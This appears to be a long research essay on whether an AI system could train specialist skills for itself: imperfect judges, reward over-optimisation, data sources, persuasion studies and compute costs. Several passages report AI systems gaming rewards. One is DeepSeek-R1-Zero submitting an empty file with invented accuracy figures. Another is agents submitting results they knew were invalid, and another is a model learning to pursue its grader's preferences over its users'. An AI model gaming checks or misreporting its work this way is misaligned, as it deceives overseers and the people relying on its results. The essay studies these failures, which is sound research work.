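
One judge accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones (J = 0.8), and another accepts 60% and 40% (J = 0.2). Late in training, the error rate p falls roughly as s/(ηJt), where t is training time and s = √(a(1 − a)) for a judge that accepts a share a of good attempts. Training with the second judge therefore takes about 6.5 times as long to reach the same low error rate, since 0.49/0.2 is about 6.5 times 0.3/0.8.

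Experiments partly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, where the theory predicts slower learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best reward on a coding task was 0.869 with both error rates at 30% and 0.892 with both at 5%, each from a single run.

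These errors were mostly random. A consistent error is much more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit it during training. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this collapse. After training with one model judge, 94.26% of a model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

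A system that is weak at negotiation probably misjudges negotiations in a few consistent ways rather than at random. For example, it might take a friendly tone as a sign of progress. A specialist trained on its judgement would then learn to be very friendly, even when that doesn't help the negotiation.

### Checking and doing

Judging work often takes less skill than producing it. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a maze, where checking a path is much easier than finding one. For language models, *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that a check is usually a choice between a few words, such as "true" or "false", while an answer requires a long sequence in which each step adds difficulty. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this gap by pooling the judgements of several models, on the assumption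 that the pooled signal starts out better than any one model's answers.

A weak system could therefore act as a teacher and train a stronger student. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization and measure it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. Suppose a weak teacher scores 60% on a test, and a larger model trained on correct labels scores 80%. If the same larger model scores 72% when trained on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. This can work because the larger model already has relevant knowledge, and imperfect labels are enough to bring it out.

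Results vary a lot by subject. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used GPT-2, a small model, as the teacher and tested several training methods on three sets of questions. A standard method recovered 61%, 27% and −11% of the gap, where the negative figure means that the student did worse than its teacher. The paper's own method, which uses weak labels more selectively, raised these figures to 65%, 35% and 15%. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their teachers when the test material differed from the training material. A specialist trained on practice negotiations would face this kind of change when used in real ones.

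Checking also gets harder as the work improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer of the surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that a checker can easily spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. If it accepted 95% of correct answers from both, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. A system training a specialist to be better than itself would therefore lose its ability to score the specialist as the training began to succeed.

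*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey, contrasts mathematics and programming, where work is easy to check, with creative writing and healthcare, where checking may be subjective or need experts. Results in strategy games and robot assembly are also easy to check. Persuasion poses a different problem, because a persuasive specialist may convince the judge that its own work is good. Checking a long-range strategy may be no easier than making one, since both mostly consist of predicting how rivals will react.

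### Over-optimising an imperfect score

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when training optimises hard for a score that is only roughly right. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human preferences. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the results. Their GPT-3 models are long out of date, but later work started from the formulas they fitted to these results.

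They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far this moved the model from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √KL, the gain R in the gold score followed these formulas:

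Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is how quickly true quality rises at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. Both depend on the proxy, and β is smaller for larger proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

This example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain is in standard deviations of the gold score.

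| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a system with only the proxy would record steady progress long after the real gain had started to shrink. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

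The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to noise. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent, normally distributed noise, the share of an apparent gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. When the noise has three times the variance of the quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average half a point better. Noise of this kind wastes effort but never makes quality fall. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any that the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

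Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. More comparisons and larger proxies both helped. The language models in this experiment were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

### What later work has found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The 2022 study had left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain:

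gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality between answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. More optimisation therefore stops helping once K exceeds roughly the logarithm of M. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain grew in line with √(ln M). If the gain were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%. The preferences in these experiments came from a large reward model, so the result still needs testing with people.

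*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether 13 models would exploit weaknesses in scoring. The tasks took several steps, such as cleaning data and then training a model on it, and each had an honest solution as well as possible shortcuts. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model with different post-training, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. In one run, R1-Zero read the checking program, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

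Agents exploited the scoring much more often in chains of five or more steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check, because the scoring used hidden data. All 13 models also exploited the scoring at least as often on harder versions of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. A system building a skill it lacks would be in a similar position, since the work is hard and it can't check the result.

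Newer agents have done worse on tasks closer to self-provisioning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents to be reward hacking. Agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid, much as some did on PostTrainBench. Prompting them to pay attention to validity lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points. The shortcuts were deliberate and the data was synthetic, so the rate may differ in ordinary research.

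The specialist can also learn to pursue the score itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one coding style and users or a developer who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies showed how far the model followed the grader, and it grew over the run. A negotiator that learned to pursue its score might negotiate well as long as it expected to be scored, then behave differently in a real deal.

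*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to detect some of this. Its Evaluator Stress Test changes features such as formatting while keeping the content the same. If the score drops sharply, the model had probably gained it through those features. On 1,200 examples from language models, 74.2% of the cases it flagged were real, and it caught 78.6% of all real cases. Using the test to correct training raised the rate at which people preferred the model's answers by 8.3 points.

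The test still needs somebody who knows what a good answer is. In the earlier version of this work, Shihab and colleagues had five experts agree on the true objective for each task, and experts also labelled the episodes used to set the detection thresholds. In a domain where the system is weak, it would have to find such experts.

### Buying or building a better signal

Designing good measurements is part of research, so a strong AI researcher could arguably obtain the signal it lacks. There is good evidence for this when the problem is careless scoring. Thaman cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% by protecting the scoring files, checking each step and restricting what agents could read, without a significant loss in task success. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model never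 trains on the same rubric twice.

A system could also test its own judge before training anything. It could pay experts to label 200 negotiations, measure how often the judge agreed with them, and estimate J. It would have to repeat the measurement as the specialist improved, since a judge that worked on early attempts may fail on later ones. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh feedback in k rounds adds βd ln k to the gain from reinforcement learning, or about 1.4βd for four rounds.

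The system can pay judges to score a skill it doesn't have. It could choose negotiators by their track record, as patients choose surgeons without knowing how to operate. Paying for their time is a matter of data collection, but there are also limits on what the system can learn from their judgements. Aouad and colleagues estimate that each further increase in gain takes many times more comparisons. Their analysis assumes that the pairs are chosen in advance, and an AI with superhuman research skill might do better by choosing each comparison based on earlier answers. Adding more model judges may not help much, because their errors overlap. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

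Expert judges are also less useful once the specialist is better than they are. For persuasion, the system could then measure donations, votes or what people believe a month later, which remain valid measures however good the persuader becomes. Paid judges could plausibly bring a specialist to the level of a good human professional, and measured results could take it further, though only as fast as people respond.

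To score long-range strategy, the system might use a prediction market. Such a market pays traders according to what eventually happens, so its price gives an estimate today of an outcome years away. But the price can reflect only what the traders know, and few people will tie up money for a decade. Opening a market on a secret plan would also reveal the plan. And a system able to influence the traders could raise the price without improving the plan, another form of reward hacking.

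## Where the training data would come from

Before a system can score attempts at a skill, it needs a source for the attempts and for the subject knowledge behind them. How much AI research skill helps with this depends on whether a computer can produce the data by itself. A computer can generate chess games, mathematical problems with checkable answers, and the results of running a program. Other data already exist because people recorded them for their own purposes. The rest can be created only when a robot handles an object or a person responds to a message.

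### Games a program plays against itself

In self-play, a program produces its own training data by playing both sides of a game. The standard example is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, then trained by playing 44 million games against itself. That is about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years.

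AlphaZero turned each game into training examples in four steps:

1. A neural network takes the current position and estimates a probability p for each legal move, and a value v between −1 and 1 for how the game is likely to end.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and returns improved move probabilities, π.
3. The program picks moves from π for both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
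4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves towards z and p moves towards π.

For each position, training reduces the penalty

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small term that discourages very large parameters. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first part of the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The network plays better with the search than without it, so it always has a slightly stronger player to imitate, and the next round of games starts from a higher level. At about 80 positions a game, 44 million games would yield some 3.5 billion examples.

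Self-play also works well for chess because one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player that no practice opponent can exploit is usually strong against strangers too. Negotiation is different because both sides can lose. Suppose two copies of a model practise dividing £10, where one proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The copies could settle on £9.90 for the proposer and 10p for the other, because 10p is better than nothing and neither copy gains by behaving differently. People often refuse such an offer because they find it unfair, but further self-play might never teach the model this.

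### Tasks made to order

Many skills are less tidy than chess but still take place on a computer. To train a model on them, developers build reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a contained setting in which the model can act, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code, and it comes with tasks and a grader that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, consulted 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies and reported these prices:

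| What the buyer gets | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Sole use of an environment or task | Four to five times the shared price |

The website figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which adds that OpenAI bought hundreds of such copies to develop its ChatGPT agent.

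A thousand tasks would therefore cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Leading AI companies can easily afford that. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. Much of the money pays people to write and check the tasks, so a system that could do this work would cut the cost sharply.

Software already generates some tasks. A typical benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, far too few for reinforcement learning, as *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue lists one synthetic collection with 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. At the prices above, paying people to write those tasks would have cost $2 million to $20 million.

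Quality is harder to produce than quantity. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck, and one researcher complained that many website copies written hastily with AI were too buggy to use. Graders also need many rounds of repair to withstand reward hacking. And a task must be the right difficulty for the model being trained. If the model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, there is a 73% chance that 64 attempts include at least one success. If it succeeds in 0.2%, the chance falls to 12%, and the model learns nothing from most of the compute spent on the task. Interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. A system with strong AI research skill should be good at setting the difficulty, because it can run the model, measure the pass rate and adjust the task.

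An AI system may do less well at deciding what the tasks should contain. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and expert prompting matter more than machine learning skill for writing tasks. That supports the critic who doubted that an AI could build a curriculum for a field in which it had no experience. But the founder was describing human contractors, and an AI system can read far more about a field before it starts writing.

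### How well agents choose and write data

A developer also has to decide which examples to include, in what proportions, and what to change when the trained model falls short. Two studies in 2026 tested agents on these decisions while holding almost everything else constant.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, gave agents a pool of 665,000 examples for training a model to answer questions about images. An agent could select 10,000 of them. A fixed procedure then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the selection and returned its average score on eight tests. Each agent had ten rounds to improve its selection.

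The model scored 28.8 without this training and 37.1 when trained on the whole pool. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own harness, averaged 33.7, recovering 59% of the gain from the whole pool. Two published selection methods from human researchers recovered 54% and 52%. Random selection averaged 31.9, recovering 37%. Much of the agents' gain therefore came from having any reasonable data at all.

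The agents ran the experiments reliably, causing fewer than ten crashes in more than 500 rounds, but they searched narrowly. In one session that Kang and colleagues print in full, the agent tried a new kind of selection in only two of the ten rounds, and in most of the others it adjusted the share of each source. Agents searched more broadly when they had to cite a published method in each round, put it into practice and adapt it, but not when they were only given a list of strategies or a set of papers. Under that rule, an agent combined two ideas, choosing examples on which the model made large errors and filtering out those that were probably noisy. The resulting selection beat the published methods with a tenth as much data.

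*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which agents had to create the training data. Four agents each tried to improve a 35-billion-parameter base model on six benchmarks of programming, terminal use, science and mathematics. Each agent had 16 hours and a $500 training budget per benchmark for all its attempts. In 58% of the 24 pairings of agent and benchmark, a later attempt beat the agent's first valid one. However, of the runs that continued after reaching their best score, 78% ended with a lower score and the rest only matched it. Some agents misjudged what the model lacked, and others wrote examples that taught the wrong behaviour. An agent can limit the damage by keeping its best version, as the stronger runs did, but it would still not be learning consistently from its results.

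The agents in this study also had help that a system might lack in a domain where it is weak. Claude Opus 4.8 produced the reasoning and worked solutions for all of them, so much of the training was distillation from a stronger model. Each agent also received sample tasks or code repositories because, Meng and colleagues warn, generated data can otherwise collapse into simple rule-based examples unlike real work. A system would have to do without both when learning a skill that no model has and few people have recorded.

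Agents can also buy data. The newsletter *Import AI*, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine learning tasks. An agent receives a task description, a few examples for checking its work, and $10, $50 or $200 for training compute and data. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, raised the average score by 45.4 points with $10 and by 58.8 with $200, while a human researcher raised it by 56.0 and 66.1. The agent gained more from the extra money than the human did, but it spent the money on skills for which the benchmark's designers already had good test data.

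### Records that already exist

A specialist system can learn a lot from existing records. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, learned from about 170,000 protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been filling since 1971. To determine a structure, a laboratory typically had to purify the protein, grow crystals of it and measure how they scattered X-rays, which could take months or years.

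DeepMind's researchers also used a model to produce more training data. For the second version of AlphaFold, published in 2021, they had a trained model predict the structures of about 350,000 more protein sequences, then trained a new model on the confident predictions and the measured structures together. This helped only because the earlier model had already learned a great deal from measured structures. Without an archive of those, even a superb AI researcher would have had to start by running laboratories or paying people to run them.

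The Protein Data Bank is unusually good training data because it pairs each protein's sequence with its measured shape in a common format. Records of persuasion rarely pair what was said with a measure of its effect. A recording of a sales call preserves what both people said, but seldom what the customer believed beforehand or would have bought anyway. Companies and governments also keep most of their negotiations private. A system can learn vocabulary, customs and common arguments from public material, but large language models have already learned much of this in pre-training.

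### How much robot data exists

Robotics has no archive of comparable size. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the shortfall at 100,000 years in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). In the abstract of a talk, he explains that he reaches this figure by using standard conversion rates to turn the words and images that train a large model into time. In a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he still described the shortage as massive, especially for handling objects.

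Public collections hold hundreds or thousands of hours of recordings. DROID, recorded with robot arms in 86 environments, has about 500 hours, according to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026). ABC-130K, released in 2026, has 3,591 hours, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). *RxBrain* (2026) describes RealOmni-Open, which has more than 13,000 hours of people doing household tasks with a handheld gripper.

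Companies have collected much more. Scale AI, which sells training data, gathered over 100,000 hours in a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. *Training power laws translate to robotics* reports that the start-up Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours, and The Robot Report gives half a million for its successor, GEN-1. If Trendflows' *The 99% Line* is right, people recorded those hours by wearing devices on their hands while they did ordinary tasks, which avoids paying an operator to steer each robot.

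| Data | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 500 | 0.06 |
| ABC-130K | 3,591 | 0.4 |
| RealOmni-Open | 13,000 | 1.5 |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 |
| Goldberg's figure for large models | 876 million | 100,000 |

Goldberg's figure is about 1,750 times the size of GEN-1's data, a gap of nearly eleven doublings. The comparison is rough because nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours as a language model, and some hours of robot data can be much more useful than others. *RxBrain* kept only 9,006 of RealOmni-Open's hours after checking them. Counts of the same dataset also differ. A training list in *RoboHarness* (2026) puts DROID at 1,007 hours, twice the Qwen figure.

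The same list shows how developers supplement data from robots. One robot model's training data totals 6,369 hours, of which 1,442 are video that people filmed from their own point of view and 1,440 come from a simulator. Robots supplied the rest, just over half. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) predicts diminishing returns from adding redundant recordings, and recommends using models to help identify what they can't yet do so that developers can collect data on that. An AI with strong research skill could help a great deal with this. Goldberg prefers to make robots useful through conventional engineering, put them to work in businesses, and collect data as they operate, which requires customers as well as research skill.

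### Coding agents that train robots

A system that needs one narrow robot skill may not have to close this gap. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, a study by Nvidia and two universities, had coding agents run training experiments on physical robots. Each of eight stations had a two-armed robot, its own computer and one agent. The work had two stages:

1. People helped an agent to build a practice environment for the task. It contained safety limits, a program that judged success from cameras and other sensors, and a routine that put the objects back for the next attempt. People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and assessed the results.
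2. The agent then worked alone. It edited the training software, ran the robot, studied recordings of what had gone wrong, and tried again.

The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. They brought robots to about 99% success on several tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, and cutting a zip tie. On Push-T, one agent with one robot needed nearly five hours, and eight agents with eight robots needed about two. Four agents took about three hours, according to Techzine.

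The larger teams finished sooner but used the robots less efficiently. One robot took five hours (5 robot-hours), four took three hours (12), and eight took two hours (16). Agents in larger teams spent more of their time summarising one another's work, and their token use rose faster than the number of robots.

The 99% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because Xiao and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot completed the task within eight retries. If eight tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of tries would complete 99% of its trials, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. The tries weren't independent, though, because the robot could react to a failure, and recovering from mistakes is a valuable skill in itself. For pins, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. A robot that failed one trial in twenty would do that about 8% of the time, so an agent that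 tested many versions might pass with one that fails that often.

Even so, a few robot-hours per skill is tiny compared with the half a million hours behind GEN-1. The agents needed so little data partly because each task was narrow and each attempt could start just before the difficult moment, such as when the pin meets the hole. They also used programs that other people had trained or written to recognise objects and plan movements. Some of what the agents learned carried over to related tasks. After the pin task, they wrote notes on what had worked, and agents that received those notes fitted a graphics card into a motherboard with a high success rate.

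ENPIRE is the best evidence so far that AI research skill can produce physical skills. Humans contributed little, but they decided what counted as success, and a self-provisioning system would have to do that itself. It would also need robots, parts and permission to use them.

### When the simulator is wrong

The agents in ENPIRE also tried Push-T in a simulator. All three solved it there, and two reached 95% success in about two hours. On real robots, two of the three failed. Xiao and colleagues say this is because friction, the robot's movements and the way objects slide all vary between trials and between machines.

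An inaccurate friction coefficient in a simulator can create a sim-to-real gap. A block starts to slide when the push exceeds its weight multiplied by the friction coefficient. A 1-kilogram block weighs about 9.8 newtons, so if the simulator sets the coefficient at 0.3, the block slides at about 2.9 newtons. A robot might learn to push gently, with 3.2 newtons, for precision. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the block needs about 3.9 newtons, so the push that worked in the simulator won't move it.

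Developers often respond with domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator's settings between attempts. A robot that practises with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.5 can't rely on a fixed push, so it has to learn to watch the block and push harder if it doesn't move. This works for factors that developers thought to vary and could model. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* identifies tasks with a lot of contact as the worst case, and robot assembly is one of these tasks.

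A good researcher would notice when a simulator was misleading. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston and Torres Contreras, 2026) tested whether agents do, using a standard laboratory problem. An agent had to work out how a material conducts and stores heat. It was given the result of one heating experiment and a program that simulated heat flow through the sample, and it could design four more experiments. It was not told that the program might be too coarse or leave out some physics, such as heat escaping through the sides. The agent had to report each property as a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

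If an agent judges its own uncertainty well, about 95% of such ranges should contain the true value. When the simulator lacked some of the physics, the figure was between 20% and 62% for most models, but 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Clark, the Claude 5.5 models did well only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models did not recover at any setting.

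The two successful models did not always identify the missing physics. Astra did so in 66% of its attempts, and Opus 5.5 in 35% at its default setting. Astra and Fable designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, for example by heating the sample only gently, so their estimates were sound even when they missed the flaw. Telling the weaker models to give wider ranges did not help. Describing the successful strategy to them improved their scores but barely increased how often their ranges contained the true value.

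The test covers one kind of physics and a small set of faults, and robot contact is much messier than heat flow. But the test suggests that the best current models have some of the caution that simulation requires. They could act on that caution because they could also run a few real experiments and compare the results.

### Conversations with people

To train a persuader on real reactions, a system has to recruit people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in Britain. The participants held more than 91,000 conversations with AI models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers used part of this data to train more persuasive models.

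The researchers first trained two open models from Meta's Llama family to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. This raised the models' effect on people's opinions by about 0.3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second method used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is the best-of-n method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied. In this experiment, it raised the effect by 2.3 points on the Llama models but by only 0.6 on the leading models of the time.

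Recruiting people for that training was affordable. At an average of nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations took about 8,400 hours. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg's group paid ordinary people to act as persuaders in a later study, that comes to roughly £100,000, excluding time for questionnaires. The gains from training were modest, though, and instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence gained as much as the reward model did. That prompt was 2.3 points more effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

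Better training methods might still get more out of such data. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the reward model added. OpenAI has not published what it changed. As well as increasing persuasiveness, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points on the Llama models.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four more experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. They compared AI models with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, some of them world champions. The models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as the fundraisers. The researchers told the models to use the fact-based strategy that had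 worked best in earlier research, and did not train them on the new conversations. The earlier data may therefore have been most useful for showing which short instruction to give the models.

The models' advantage came largely from how fast they could supply information. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters they had coached. This advantage needs no specialist training data, so it is more an example of direct transfer than of self-provisioning. The advantage may not hold when the listener already knows the speaker or has a lot to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

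Data on lasting persuasion is much harder to collect. When the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Of the 4,055 people in the first three experiments, 2,782 answered. The number of people needed to measure an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so if answers vary as much as before, measuring the later effect with the same relative precision would take (12.9 / 1.9)² ≈ 46 times as many people. A system training for lasting change would need those people and would have to wait months for each round of results. In the charity experiment, neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

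### Comparable cases for long-range strategy

There are thousands of books about strategy, but few historical cases closely resemble one another. Suppose the success of a company's move into a foreign market depends on ten features, each either present or absent, such as a strong local rival or a stable currency. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a database of 10,000 past moves would hold about ten cases of each on average. With twenty features there are over a million combinations, most of which would never have occurred. A model can learn from fewer cases if the effect of each feature doesn't depend on the others, but in strategy the features often interact. For example, a price cut that would ruin a poor rival might provoke a rich one into a longer fight.

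The records are also incomplete. They usually include only the option that a leader chose. People write more histories of successful companies than of failed ones, which makes risky decisions look wiser than they were. Old cases lose relevance as technology, laws and rivals change, so the supply of useful cases grows more slowly than the number of records.

Simulated cases could supply some of what is missing. A program can represent a company with suppliers, customers and competitors, simulate ten years in minutes, and start again with one decision changed. This practice would probably teach useful habits, such as keeping a cash reserve and following a plan through many steps. But the simulated competitors behave as the designer expects or as a language model predicts. A strategist could learn to exploit those assumptions, much as two copies of a model could learn a split of £10 that people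 would refuse. Varying the assumptions from run to run, as roboticists vary friction in simulation, would favour plans that work under many sets of assumptions, but the simulator would still leave out reactions that nobody had thought of.

For physical tasks, a system can correct a poor simulator by trying the skill in the real world. The ENPIRE agents did so within hours, and Astra and Fable could check the heat simulator against real measurements. A strategist who plans over a decade gets very few such checks. A system could run many small businesses to get results sooner, but a small online shop rarely faces a determined rival. The lessons might also not apply to an alliance or a large company.

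### The verdict for the four example skills

Training data should not limit a system that is learning a strategy game. A program with the rules can play as many games as its compute allows, and even the first game is useful for training.

**Robot assembly.** A system with access to robots could probably collect enough data for a single operation, such as seating a particular part, in hours or days. Data for general dexterity with unfamiliar objects is harder to get, because even the largest datasets may be far too small and simulators are least accurate where parts touch.

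Current models need little extra data to be persuasive in text, and a system can buy conversations with strangers at a moderate price. But lasting influence, high-stakes negotiation and persuasion within existing relationships all require data that is slow to collect or that its owners keep private. AI research skill would help a system learn more from each conversation, though people would still have to take part.

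**Long-range strategy.** There are too few real cases to train on, and neither money nor better training methods can quickly produce many more. Simulation could improve a system's planning in general, but the system would have no reliable way to check whether the strategies it learned there would work against real opponents.

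## How much computing power it would take

Self-play, simulators and generated tasks all replace scarce data with computation, so a system that relied on them would need a lot of processors. A simple budget for the compute is

C = Σ (n × e + f) + a

The sum runs over the skills to be added. For each skill, n is the number of experiments and e is the average compute per experiment. f is the compute for the final training run, which produces the model the system keeps. a is the compute for running the agents, also language models, that plan the work, write the code and read the results.

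Suppose a specialist needs 100 experiments, each a tenth the size of the final run. The experiments then use 10f of compute and the whole project uses 11f, plus the compute for the agents. Real companies spend in roughly this proportion. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Total spending was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. A company that copies known methods should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's share fits this because it is much larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is only slightly larger, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

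Experiments can also limit the size of a company's final training run. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, one reason is that scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing and good data, and OpenAI was short of time.

The agents' share of the cost depends on the size of the job. In PostTrainBench, an hour on an H100 processor cost $2.50 to $3, so a ten-hour attempt cost up to $30. Rank and colleagues paid about $600 to $750 in fees to run Claude Opus 4.6 on all 28 tasks, or $21 to $27 a task, which nearly doubled the total cost. Running GPT-5.2 on the whole set cost less than $35. In 2024, before agents could do much of this work, some of the eight researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought that the compute needed by agents running their own experiments might hold back automation. OpenAI reported in July 2026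 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not publish the starting level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that the agents' share of spending is small.

### What known specialists cost

Converting processor time into arithmetic operations (FLOP) makes projects easier to compare. An H100 GPU can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, in the number format common in training, so one GPU-hour is at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, the ten GPU-hours of a PostTrainBench attempt come to 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the 3,000 GPU-hours of InnovationEval to 1.1 × 10²². The largest published training estimate as of September 2025 was Epoch AI's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, about 46,000 times the InnovationEval budget.

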